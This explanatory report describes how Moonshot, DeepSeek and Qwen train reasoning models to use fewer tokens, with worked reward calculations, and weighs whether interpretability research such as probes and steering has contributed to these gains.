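# What frontier AI developers disclose about making reasoning models use fewer tokens

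## What token efficiency means and where interpretability could enter

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens in the chain of thought are called reasoning tokens, to distinguish them from the tokens in the answer. Reasoning models have brought large gains in mathematics, science and programming, but they use many tokens to do so, and developers now advertise models that solve the same problems with fewer.

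Developers have disclosed part of how they make reasoning models use fewer tokens. Their accounts are relevant to whether interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activations and weights represent and do, has contributed. That question matters to people in AI safety because much interpretability research aims to make AI safer, but some researchers worry that it also makes AI more capable.

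### Why long reasoning costs money and time

A model generates tokens one at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. The answer can't begin until the chain of thought is finished. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) write that this reasoning adds delay and uses processor time and energy, and that users routinely wait tens of seconds for the first word of an answer.

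Users pay for the reasoning too. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, customers who use its models through the programming interface cannot see the reasoning tokens, but OpenAI bills for them, and they take up room in the context window (the limited span of text a model can work with at once). In an example from a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 tokens at the output price, so about nine-tenths of that charge is for text the customer never sees.

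Some of the text a reasoning model generates doesn't improve its answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines overthinking as generating additional thought tokens that don't improve performance. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) gives the example of a complete chain of thought in reply to "What is 2 + 3?". Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, collect studies in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls. Wrong answers also tend to follow longer chains than right ones, though this may be because hard problems lead to both longer chains and more errors.

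Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning is redundant. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, cut each one off after every step in turn, and forced the model to answer immediately. If the correct answer first appears after step *k* of a chain with *N* steps, the redundancy is 1 − *k*/*N*, so a 40-step chain that could have stopped after step 8 is 80% redundant. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four models and two sets of mathematics problems. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the model could answer correctly after just the first step in at least half of the chains.

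These figures are best read as an upper limit on what a developer could save. The procedure covers only successful attempts, and it finds the stopping point by checking against the known answer, which isn't available when the model is in use. Forcing an answer after one step also mostly measures what the model can do with hardly any reasoning. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same shortened chains to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, redundancy was between 31% and 60%.

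### Three meanings of efficiency

Technical reports use "efficiency" for at least three quantities. For reasoning models, token efficiency means solving the same tasks equally well with fewer generated tokens.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses "token efficiency" to mean the learning signal a model gets from each token of training text. Moonshot credits much of its gain to Muon, an optimizer, the rule that turns training errors into changes to the model's weights. In the company's earlier experiments, Muon clearly beat the standard optimizer, AdamW, with the same amount of computation and data. Moonshot also had a language model rephrase training texts. Training once on each of ten rephrasings gave 28.94% on a test of factual knowledge, against 23.76% for training ten times on the original text. These gains don't concern the length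 of answers, since a model can learn more from each training token and still write chains of thought as long as before. The scores in the report come from K2 running without extended reasoning.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses "efficiency" to mean less computation per generated token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a context of one million tokens, the V4-Pro model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. These reductions come largely from a redesign of attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. V4 compresses its stored record of that text. DeepSeek presents the lower computation per token as a way to make longer reasoning practical, so this kind of efficiency can increase the number of tokens used.

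The cost of a task is the number of tokens times the cost per token. With invented prices:

| | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | $10 | $0.20 |
| Shorter reasoning | 10,000 | $10 | $0.10 |
| Cheaper tokens | 20,000 | $5 | $0.10 |
| Cheaper tokens, longer reasoning | 50,000 | $5 | $0.25 |

A customer who sees only the bill cannot tell the second row from the third. Accuracy also affects the cost per solved task. At ten cents an attempt, a model that succeeds 80% of the time costs 12.5 cents per solved task, while one that succeeds 50% of the time costs 20 cents, which cancels the saving.

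The two factors are slightly linked, because shorter reasoning also reduces the average computation per token a little. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text of *T* tokens needs roughly *T*²/2 comparisons, and halving the length cuts that part of the work to a quarter. Reducing the computation per token does not by itself shorten the reasoning.

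### How training rewards reasoning

Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning (RL). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes an attempt at a problem, a checker scores it, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Training is difficult because a single score at the end of a rollout has to guide the choice of thousands of tokens.

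DeepSeek uses a method that samples several rollouts for the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct rollouts score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If one correct rollout took 2,000 tokens and the other 9,000, both get the same credit, so training also reinforces any tokens in the longer one that didn't help reach the answer.

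A reward that ignores length does not favour the shorter of two correct rollouts. Zhai and colleagues prove the stronger claim that, under any reward that depends only on the outcome, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. The theorem fits poorly with studies in which accuracy falls once reasoning runs too long, because in that range a reward for correct answers already favours stopping.

A length penalty gives the two correct rollouts different scores. If it deducts 0.05 for every thousand tokens, they score 0.90 and 0.55. A developer only has to count tokens to apply it.

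### Where interpretability begins

A length penalty is therefore a black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs, outputs and rewards. Interpretability researchers study the computation between input and output. As a model processes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers try to work out what these represent. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the likely answer, from the activations. Another is steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or suppressing particular directions in the activations.

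*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain how a model computes its outputs. The work must engage with the model's internals, and it must intervene on them to support causal claims. A probe that only reads activations fails the second condition. But a probe used to decide when a model should stop reasoning saves tokens even if no one has established what causes what, so this test is too strict for deciding whether interpretability deserves credit for shorter reasoning. A method need only rely on an interpretation of something inside the model.

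Reading the chain of thought is a black-box method, because the chain of thought is output. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) show why the distinction matters. They tried to predict a reasoning model's final answer partway through its chain of thought in three ways: with a probe on its activations, by forcing an early answer, and by having a second language model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that is mostly recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer correctly far earlier than the second model did. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of the three methods rose more nearly together, most closely for DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that on easy questions, the activations can hold information that the text does not yet show.

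Some rules for stopping a model early use its confidence in the tokens it is about to write. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) groups two such rules with a probe under the heading of internal states. However, the two rules need only the model's output probabilities, so only the probe interprets activations.

Monitoring activation sizes to keep training stable is the hardest case to classify. In a trial run for *Kimi K2*, attention scores climbed past 1,000, a level that often makes training break down. Moonshot's fix shrinks the responsible weights whenever a score passes 100. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's training error to extreme values in certain layers and clamped those values to a fixed range, though *DeepSeek-V4* says the reason this works "remains an open question". Both companies looked inside the model and intervened, so on a literal reading they come close to meeting both of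 the survey's conditions. But they checked only whether the numbers were too big, not what they represented, which makes this numerical engineering. Even if it counts as interpretability, its purpose in both reports is to stabilize training and is unrelated to the length of reasoning.

### Four ways interpretability could shorten reasoning

Interpretability could be used to diagnose waste, to suggest a training reward that doesn't itself require access to the model's internals, to supply the training signal directly, or to steer or stop the trained model during use.

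Diagnosis means finding the parts of the reasoning that don't contribute to the answer. In 215 of 522 answers by DeepSeek-R1 on the recall test, the probe that Boppana and colleagues trained predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence at every step. Hu and colleagues cite related evidence that activations encode whether an answer is correct while the model goes on checking it. However, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a probe that did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first stated the final answer, but reached an accuracy of 0.857 one token before. That probe detected a word about to appear, which doesn't necessarily mean the model had already decided. This objection is weaker for the 215 answers, because the probe could predict those from the first step.

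A diagnosis from interpretability can also suggest a training reward. If probes show that little changes inside a model after it first writes the correct answer, a team might penalise every later token, and applying that penalty requires only the text. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses this kind of penalty without probes, and reports responses 28% shorter and accuracy 1.6 points lower for an 8-billion-parameter model. The idea can come as easily from reading chains of thought as from reading activations, and the training code would look the same either way, so only developers' own accounts of where the idea came from would reveal whether interpretability had helped.

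Activations can supply the reward directly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to detect whether a model had properly withdrawn or corrected a doubtful factual claim, then used the probes' scores as the reward in RL. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own; the rest depended on probes that flagged doubtful claims during writing and on the corrections that followed. The work aimed to reduce false claims, but the same design could in principle reward a model for stopping once a probe indicates that it has settled on an answer.

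The last possibility is to steer the model or stop it early, without changing its weights. *VERS* (2026) describes a steering method that takes the average difference between a model's activations in long and short chains of thought and adds it while the model writes. *Reflection Steering* (2026) also cuts tokens without retraining, though it preserves accuracy best on mathematics. Stopping the model early is simpler. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe estimates whether each intermediate answer is correct, and generation ends when the estimate passes a threshold. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) instead looks for the point after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer. Using a threshold of 95% confidence, Boppana and colleagues saved 68% of tokens on the recall test and kept 97% of the original performance. However, their probe only had to choose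 among four letters and could not have written a proof or a program.

### Spillover and counterfactual contribution

Spillover is a gain in capability that results from research done for understanding or safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists it among the ways such research could do harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes the effect in a formal model, where extra computing power for safety can also speed up capabilities. Using fewer tokens counts as a gain in capability because a model that needs half as many tokens can make twice as many attempts on the same budget. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging safety work by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities. By that standard, research that greatly improves oversight could be justified even if it also slightly reduces token use.

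The size of the spillover depends on what developers would have done otherwise. A method's counterfactual contribution is its gain over the best available alternative. If a reward based on probes cut reasoning tokens by 35%, and a plain length penalty cut them by 30% at the same accuracy, interpretability would have contributed 5 percentage points. Barez and colleagues apply a similar test to safety applications, asking whether the same tasks can be done just as well without interpretability.

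Waste can be diagnosed well without interpretability. Zhai and colleagues found plenty of it by cutting reasoning chains short and reading the answers. Using this method to stop a model in use requires extra passes through the network for every trial answer, whereas a probe reads activations that the model has already computed. A probe might therefore add little to diagnosis but still take less computation to stop a model from overthinking.

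## Moonshot's published methods for shorter reasoning

Moonshot AI has published the reward formulas it uses to shorten its models' reasoning, in enough detail to calculate their effect on a single rollout. Its reports also show that it changed its method after finding a fault in the earlier one.

### The length reward in Kimi k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* is the technical report on a reasoning model that Moonshot released in January 2025. The model's responses grew much longer during RL. The longer responses scored better, but they made training and use expensive, and Moonshot adds that people often dislike overthinking. Moonshot therefore added a reward for shorter responses to the reward for correct answers.

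For each problem the model writes a group of responses. Let *L* be the length of one response in tokens, and let *L*min and *L*max be the shortest and longest lengths in the group, counting right and wrong responses alike. Moonshot computes a length score:

*s* = 0.5 − (*L* − *L*min) / (*L*max − *L*min)

The score *s* runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives *s* as its length reward. A wrong response receives *s* only when *s* is negative, and otherwise receives zero, so a wrong response earns no bonus for being short. If all the responses have the same length, the length reward is zero. Moonshot multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

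Here is the calculation for four invented responses, with an invented weight of 0.2:

| Response | Tokens | *s* | Length reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Long, correct | 9,000 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0.925 |
| Short, wrong | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, wrong | 10,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 |

Moonshot's training, like DeepSeek's, compares each response's total with the group's average, which is about 0.48 here. Both correct responses are above average, so training makes both more likely, but it favours the short one (0.62 above) over the long one (0.44 above).

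When a problem is easy enough that every response in the group is correct, the ordinary reward is the same for all of them and becomes zero when training subtracts the average. Only the length reward is left, so training makes every response of above-average length less likely. The formula therefore pushes most clearly toward shorter responses on problems the model already solves reliably.

A weakness of the formula is that it measures length only relative to the group. If a group's shortest and longest responses are both correct, they score 0.5 and −0.5 whether they have 5,000 and 5,010 tokens or 2,000 and 50,000. Unless all the responses are the same length, the longest is always penalized, so training keeps pushing the model toward shorter responses however concise it has become.

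Moonshot found in early experiments that the length reward could slow the first part of training. It therefore trained without the length reward at first, then applied it at a constant strength for the rest of the run.

Moonshot also tolerated long attempts because it wanted its model to learn from recovering after mistakes. It therefore left out the value network, a second model that RL systems often use to estimate, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt is going. A value network would penalize a wrong step even if the model later noticed the error and recovered. The length reward does lower the total reward for an attempt with a detour, since the detour adds tokens, but it doesn't identify which tokens were the detour.

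Moonshot's training system also detects repeated sequences while the model is writing. It ends those attempts early and can penalise them further. Like the length reward, this method requires only the text the model writes.

### Making a short reasoner out of a long one

*Kimi k1.5* also describes four methods, which Moonshot calls "long2short", for transferring abilities from a model with long chains of thought to a model with short ones.

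- **Model merging** averages the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning model. It needs no further training.
- **Shortest rejection sampling** draws eight responses to the same problem and keeps the shortest correct one as an example for the model to imitate.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Moonshot prefers the shortest correct response. It rejects longer wrong responses, and also correct ones that pass a threshold of 1.5 times the preferred length. If the shortest correct response has 2,000 tokens, a correct response of 6,000 tokens becomes a rejected example, but one of 2,400 does not.
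- **Long2short RL** starts from the model with the best balance of performance and length after ordinary RL. Moonshot then runs a separate RL phase with the length reward switched on and a much lower limit on the length of a rollout. The lower limit penalises responses that run past it, even those that might have been correct.

Three of these methods need only response lengths and a check on the answers. Merging works directly on the weights, but Moonshot averages them without working out what any of them represent, so merging involves no more interpretation than ordinary training does.

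The short-reasoning version of k1.5 scored 94.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 1.6 points below the long-reasoning version's 96.2%. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 60.8%, 16.7 points below the long version's 77.5%. Moonshot built the short version with a combination of ordinary fine-tuning, RL and long2short methods, so these gaps do not show the effect of any one method. On AIME, at least, the loss of accuracy is too large for the shorter reasoning to count as token efficiency.

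### Token budgets and the problem they caused

Moonshot's later reports use token budgets instead of relative length. A token budget is an absolute limit, and a response loses reward for its length only if it exceeds that limit. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) cites the work on k1.5 and K2 for the finding that a budget suited to each problem makes the chain of thought more concise. Since K2 ran without extended reasoning, the scores in *Kimi K2* show little about how far a budget can shorten a long chain.

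Moonshot then found a side effect it calls length-overfitting. Models trained under rigid token budgets often failed to benefit when later allowed more tokens. They kept cutting their reasoning short, even on complex problems that needed more.

The reward is a likely cause. If a problem takes 20,000 tokens to solve and the budget is 8,000, successful attempts get no reward, so training never reinforces steps that lead to a solution only after 8,000 tokens. The model still gets rewards for short solutions to other problems, so it learns to reason briefly on every problem.

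### How Toggle works

Moonshot uses a training method called Toggle, which alternates between a phase with a token budget and a phase without one. *Kimi K2.5* gives the full rule, in which training switches between the two phases every *m* iterations.

In the budget-limited phase, a correct response keeps its reward if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- its length is within the problem's token budget, or
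- the model's average accuracy on that problem is below a threshold, λ.

A correct response that meets neither condition gets a reward of zero. In the standard phase, every correct response keeps its reward, up to the maximum length the training system allows.

Moonshot sets each problem's budget at the beginning of training, using the lengths of the model's correct responses to that problem. The budget is a chosen percentile, ρ, of those lengths, and it stays fixed for the rest of training. A lower percentile gives a tighter budget.

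Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets six right. The correct attempts take 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, and the wrong ones take 7,000 and 15,000. If ρ is 50, the budget is the median length of the correct attempts, or 5,500 tokens. Let λ be 0.5. The model's accuracy is 6/8, or 0.75, which is above the threshold, so the budget applies.

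| Attempts | Reward, budget-limited phase | Compared with average (0.375) | Reward, standard phase | Compared with average (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens | 1 | +0.625 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Correct: 6,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens | 0 | −0.375 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Wrong: 7,000 and 15,000 tokens | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.75 |

In the budget-limited phase, training makes the three long correct attempts less likely, exactly as it does the wrong ones. In the standard phase, it reinforces the long correct attempts as strongly as the short correct ones.

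Now suppose the problem is harder and the model gets only three of eight attempts right. Its accuracy is 0.375, which is below λ, so all three correct attempts keep their reward in both phases, however long they are. This exception lets the model use long reasoning on problems it is still learning to solve. It also limits how much accuracy the model loses from shortening, because if a tight budget pushes accuracy on a problem below λ, Toggle stops enforcing the budget on that problem until accuracy recovers.

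When its budget applies, Toggle is harsher than the length reward in k1.5, because a correct answer one token over the budget gets no reward. But once the model's answers fit the budget, Toggle gives it no incentive to shorten them further, whereas the k1.5 formula keeps penalising the longest response in each group. Toggle's budget is also fixed, so it doesn't tighten if the model later finds a much shorter solution. Toggle sets no budget for a problem that the model fails to solve even once at the start.

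How much the switching itself contributes is less clear. Averaged over both phases, a correct attempt over the budget receives half the normal reward. A rule that always gave such an attempt a reward of 0.5 would produce the same average push on the eight attempts above. In practice, the two rules could lead to different models, because the model changes during each phase and writes new attempts. Moonshot's headline result gives the saving from Toggle as a whole, so it does not separate the benefit of alternating from the benefit of having a budget.

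### What Toggle saved

Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025. Output tokens fell by 25 to 30% on average, and responses became shorter on nearly all the benchmarks. Moonshot calls the effect on performance negligible.

When Moonshot applied Toggle only to mathematics and programming problems, the model also wrote less on the science questions of GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with only a marginal drop in accuracy. Toggle sets budgets for individual training problems, so the model could not have learned a budget for these questions and must have learned to write less in general.

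Moonshot also observed that repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer in the chain of thought after training. Toggle doesn't need anyone to identify repeated checks as wasteful beforehand, because attempts without them are shorter and more likely to fit the budget. Moonshot's observation is about the model's writing, and the company gives no analysis of activations to show whether the removed checks had served any function inside the model.

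Toggle's saving is much smaller than the redundancy that Zhai and colleagues measured in other models, but a model trained with Toggle has to determine when to stop without access to the correct answer.

The finished K2.5 model shows a less even pattern. *Kimi K2.5* compares its scores and average output lengths with those of K2 Thinking on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | K2 Thinking: score (tokens) | K2.5: score (tokens) | Change in tokens |
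|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.5 (30,000) | 96.1 (25,000) | −17% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 89.4 (35,000) | 95.4 (27,000) | −23% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 89.2 (32,000) | 91.1 (24,000) | −25% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6 (37,000) | 81.8 (36,000) | −3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.6 (25,000) | 85.0 (18,000) | −28% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.5 (13,000) | 87.6 (14,000) | +8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 23.9 (29,000) | 31.5 (24,000) | −17% |

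K2.5 scored higher on all seven benchmarks and used about 15% fewer tokens on average, though it used slightly more on GPQA. K2.5 also had a great deal of additional training on text and images, so these differences do not isolate the effect of Toggle. They do show that the reduction measured in a controlled test of one method can differ from the reduction a user sees from one released model to the next.

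The same comparison includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which used about 40% fewer tokens than K2.5 across the seven benchmarks and scored higher on six of them. Models divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons between developers are rougher than those within a model family. Even so, Moonshot's model did not have the shortest reasoning available at the time, even with Toggle.

*Kimi K2.5* also describes Agent Swarm, a feature that shortens the user's wait but may generate just as many tokens as before, or more. A main model divides a task among copies that work at the same time, which cuts the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 on a broad search task. Moonshot measures the work in "critical steps", which count the main model's steps plus those of the longest branch in each parallel stage. If the main model takes one step and three copies take 5, 8 and 20 steps, the count is 21, although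 the system has taken 34 steps in total.

### K2.7-Code and the effort levels of K3

In June 2026 Moonshot announced K2.7-Code, a coding model that it said used about 30% fewer thinking tokens. It is plausible that Moonshot used Toggle again, since it had already used Toggle on programming problems and the reduction is close to Toggle's. The similar percentages are weak evidence of a shared method, though, because Toggle's figure covers all output tokens, not just thinking tokens, and Moonshot's other techniques can also shorten reasoning.

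Moonshot began to train a model for several amounts of reasoning with Kimi K3, in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL at "multiple reasoning-effort levels" in general, agentic (using tools over many steps) and coding domains. Two outside readings of the technical report, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* and the study notes by Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, count nine specialised models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels.

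Moonshot merged the nine models into one by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. According to a newsletter summary, also called *Kimi K3*, the teacher depends on the domain and the effort level. For a coding problem at low effort, the student learns from the low-effort coding teacher. If that teacher gives a high probability to ending the reasoning at some point, the student becomes more likely to end it there. A cap on the reward limits how much the signal can vary.

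Distillation can pass on short reasoning, but the low-effort teachers first have to learn it. Neither the abstract nor these three accounts explain how Moonshot taught them. The newsletter summary mentions "budget-controlled agentic RL" when it places K3 among earlier work. The phrase suggests some form of token budget, but the summary gives no formula. It is therefore uncertain whether Toggle or a successor produced K3's low-effort mode.

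An effort level also differs from an improvement in token efficiency, because it lets the user accept a less reliable answer in return for less reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested K3 at three levels. On one set of tasks, accuracy was 65.7% at the lowest level, 89.0% at the middle one and 90.7% at the highest. The 1.7-point difference between the highest and middle levels is well within the margin of error, so any tokens saved by choosing the middle level are close to a true gain in efficiency. Going from the middle level to the lowest reduced accuracy by more than 20 points. On two versions of a test with 44 programming tasks, even the middle level scored well below the highest, at 79.5% against 93.2% in one version and 52.3% against 70.5% in the other, though the margins of error are wide with so few tasks.

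Moonshot launched K3 with maximum effort as the default and planned to add low and high levels later, according to the announcement on its product site (Kimi, 2026). All of its K3 results in that announcement and on the *Kimi K3* model card are at maximum effort, so they can't be used to compare effort levels. The newsletter summary reports that K3 completed tasks on BrowseComp, a web research test, for $2.03 each, half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a similar score. Cheaper tokens alone could explain this result, even if K3 used no fewer of them.

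More reasoning does not always help Moonshot's models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested six models at their default setting and at high effort. High effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, by 3.7. On 28 tests of initiative, in which a model should notice a problem that nobody has assigned to it, K3.1 Pro passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens per run but used its tools 54 times instead of 89. The evaluators conclude that it concentrated on its assigned task and read less of the shared workspace, where it would have found the problem. For tasks like these, training a model to write less could improve its results and lower its cost, provided that it explores the workspace more instead.

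### Whether the reports credit interpretability

A search for interpretability would match several words in Moonshot's reports. The table lists the closest matches and their meanings in context.

| Report | Passages covered | Closest matches |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | Training methods, including the length reward and long2short | "Interpretable" describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning. "Activations" occurs in the phrase "long-CoT activations", in a short overview of long2short |
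| *Kimi K2* | Pre-training, fine-tuning, and the tasks and rewards used in RL | "Activations" are intermediate values that take up memory. "Probe" is a verb for instructions that test a model's weak points |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Main text | "Activation" means either values held in memory or the bringing out of a skill |
| *Kimi K3* | Abstract, and Moonshot's launch announcement | "Activated" parameters are those in use for a given token. "Activation control" refers to a component of the network |

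None of these passages credits interpretability with shortening the models' reasoning.

For k1.5, Moonshot compared two reward models that judge whether a mathematical answer is correct. The first outputs only a score, and the second reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. In manual spot checks, the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second about 98.5%. Moonshot used the second, and it calls the resulting reward signals more interpretable because people can read the reward model's reasoning.

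*Kimi K2* includes maps of embeddings for the software tools in K2's training data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text or another item. Moonshot had collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and it used the maps to show that the two collections covered different areas. Similar maps are common in interpretability research, but these describe the variety of the training data and do not explain how K2 reasons.

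K3, like K2, uses some numerical engineering. According to the newsletter summary, one component of K3 caps certain values inside the network at 100, which suppresses extreme activations and makes training more stable. The summary also reports a "mechanistic finding" about the image-processing part of K3, which concerns sudden jumps in the size of training updates. Neither concerns the length of reasoning.

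Moonshot's account of how it developed Toggle also suggests that the method did not depend on interpretability. Moonshot saw that models trained under rigid budgets failed to make use of extra tokens, and it designed Toggle to correct this. Anyone can observe this failure by giving a model a larger budget and checking its answers. Running Toggle requires only the length of each response, a check on its correctness and a count of training iterations. To show that interpretability adds a benefit, a team would have to improve on Toggle's 25 to 30% reduction in tokens with the same model and tasks, at the same accuracy.

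## What DeepSeek and Qwen report about reasoning length

DeepSeek also uses length penalties, but it disclosed the details more gradually than Moonshot did. Its early reasoning models wrote longer and longer chains of thought, and DeepSeek did not publish a full penalty formula until September 2026. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, explained in 2025 how users can turn reasoning off or cap its length.

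### From longer reasoning to shorter

At the end of 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* listed expanding its models' "reasoning length and depth" among DeepSeek's plans. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, its first widely used reasoning model. In the R1 report, DeepSeek showed that the average response of an experimental version, R1-Zero, grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during RL, although nothing in the reward favoured length. With an update to R1 in May 2025, average use on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question, while accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%.

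DeepSeek first advertised a reduction in token use with V3.1, in August 2025. In its Chinese release notes, it said that "chain-of-thought compression training" had cut output tokens by 20 to 50% compared with the updated R1, at the same average performance. The notes gave no details of the training.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), DeepSeek writes that "token efficiency remains a challenge", because V3.2 usually needs more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce output of the same quality. To get the best possible results, DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker length penalty than the standard model's. The variant reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics.

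### How DeepSeek trained V4's reasoning modes

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 with three modes. The model answers without a chain of thought in Non-think mode, reasons at moderate length in Think High, and reasons for as long as it can in Think Max. The paper *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek produced these modes.

DeepSeek first trains specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic work. It fine-tunes each one on examples from its area, then trains it with RL. During RL, DeepSeek varies the length penalty and the context window by mode. Think Max has a weaker penalty and a longer window than Think High. The window caps the length of a rollout, so a solution that doesn't fit can't earn a reward.

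For Think Max, DeepSeek also adds an instruction to the start of the system prompt, the text that sets a model's general behaviour before the user's first message. The instruction includes the words "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and requires the model to write out every intermediate step, alternative and rejected hypothesis. It therefore requires much of the text that a length penalty discourages.

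The scores of V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, show where the extra reasoning helps:

| Benchmark | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| SWE Verified (software repairs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

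Think High gets most of the benefit on every benchmark. Think Max adds the most on Apex, where it scores 10.9 points higher than Think High. DeepSeek also tested the modes with different context windows, 128,000 tokens for Think High and 384,000 for Think Max, so the gap between their scores combines the effects of the penalty, the window and the instruction.

### How distillation combines the specialists

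DeepSeek then combines the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, the technique that Moonshot later used for K3. The specialists act as teachers, and the student learns to match their probabilities on text it writes itself. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and minimized this quantity:

*L*(θ) = Σ *w*ᵢ · *D*KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is teacher *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that teacher. *D*KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At each position in the text, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, averaged over every possible next token and weighted by the student's probabilities. It is zero when student and teacher agree exactly.

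Suppose that, at some point in a chain of thought, the teacher assigns a 60% probability to ending the reasoning and the student assigns only 10%. If we group all other tokens together, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.55. If the student raises its probability of stopping to 50%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. Training therefore pushes the student to stop where the teacher would, even though the formula doesn't count tokens. Because the teacher was already trained with a length penalty, the student learns short reasoning from it.

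One version of the method saves computing resources by comparing the student and teacher only on the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so it compares their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000. Storing all those probabilities for every position would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the activations from each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities from them when needed.

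### Keeping earlier reasoning

An agent can also waste tokens by working out the same thing twice. V3.2 kept its reasoning while it used tools but discarded it when the user sent a new message. If an agent had worked out how a program was organized and the user then asked for a change, it had to work that out again. DeepSeek calls this "unnecessary token waste". V4 keeps all of its reasoning across user messages in conversations that involve tools.

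Keeping old reasoning saves tokens, but it takes up room in the context window, and the model has to process it again or store it. V4's more efficient attention reduces this burden. In ordinary conversations, where old reasoning is less useful, V4 still discards it. Some agent software passes tool results to the model as if they were user messages, and V4 may not keep its reasoning in that case. DeepSeek gives no figure for the tokens saved. The method only requires storing text, and it doesn't shorten individual chains of thought.

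### What DeepSeek left out of the V4 report

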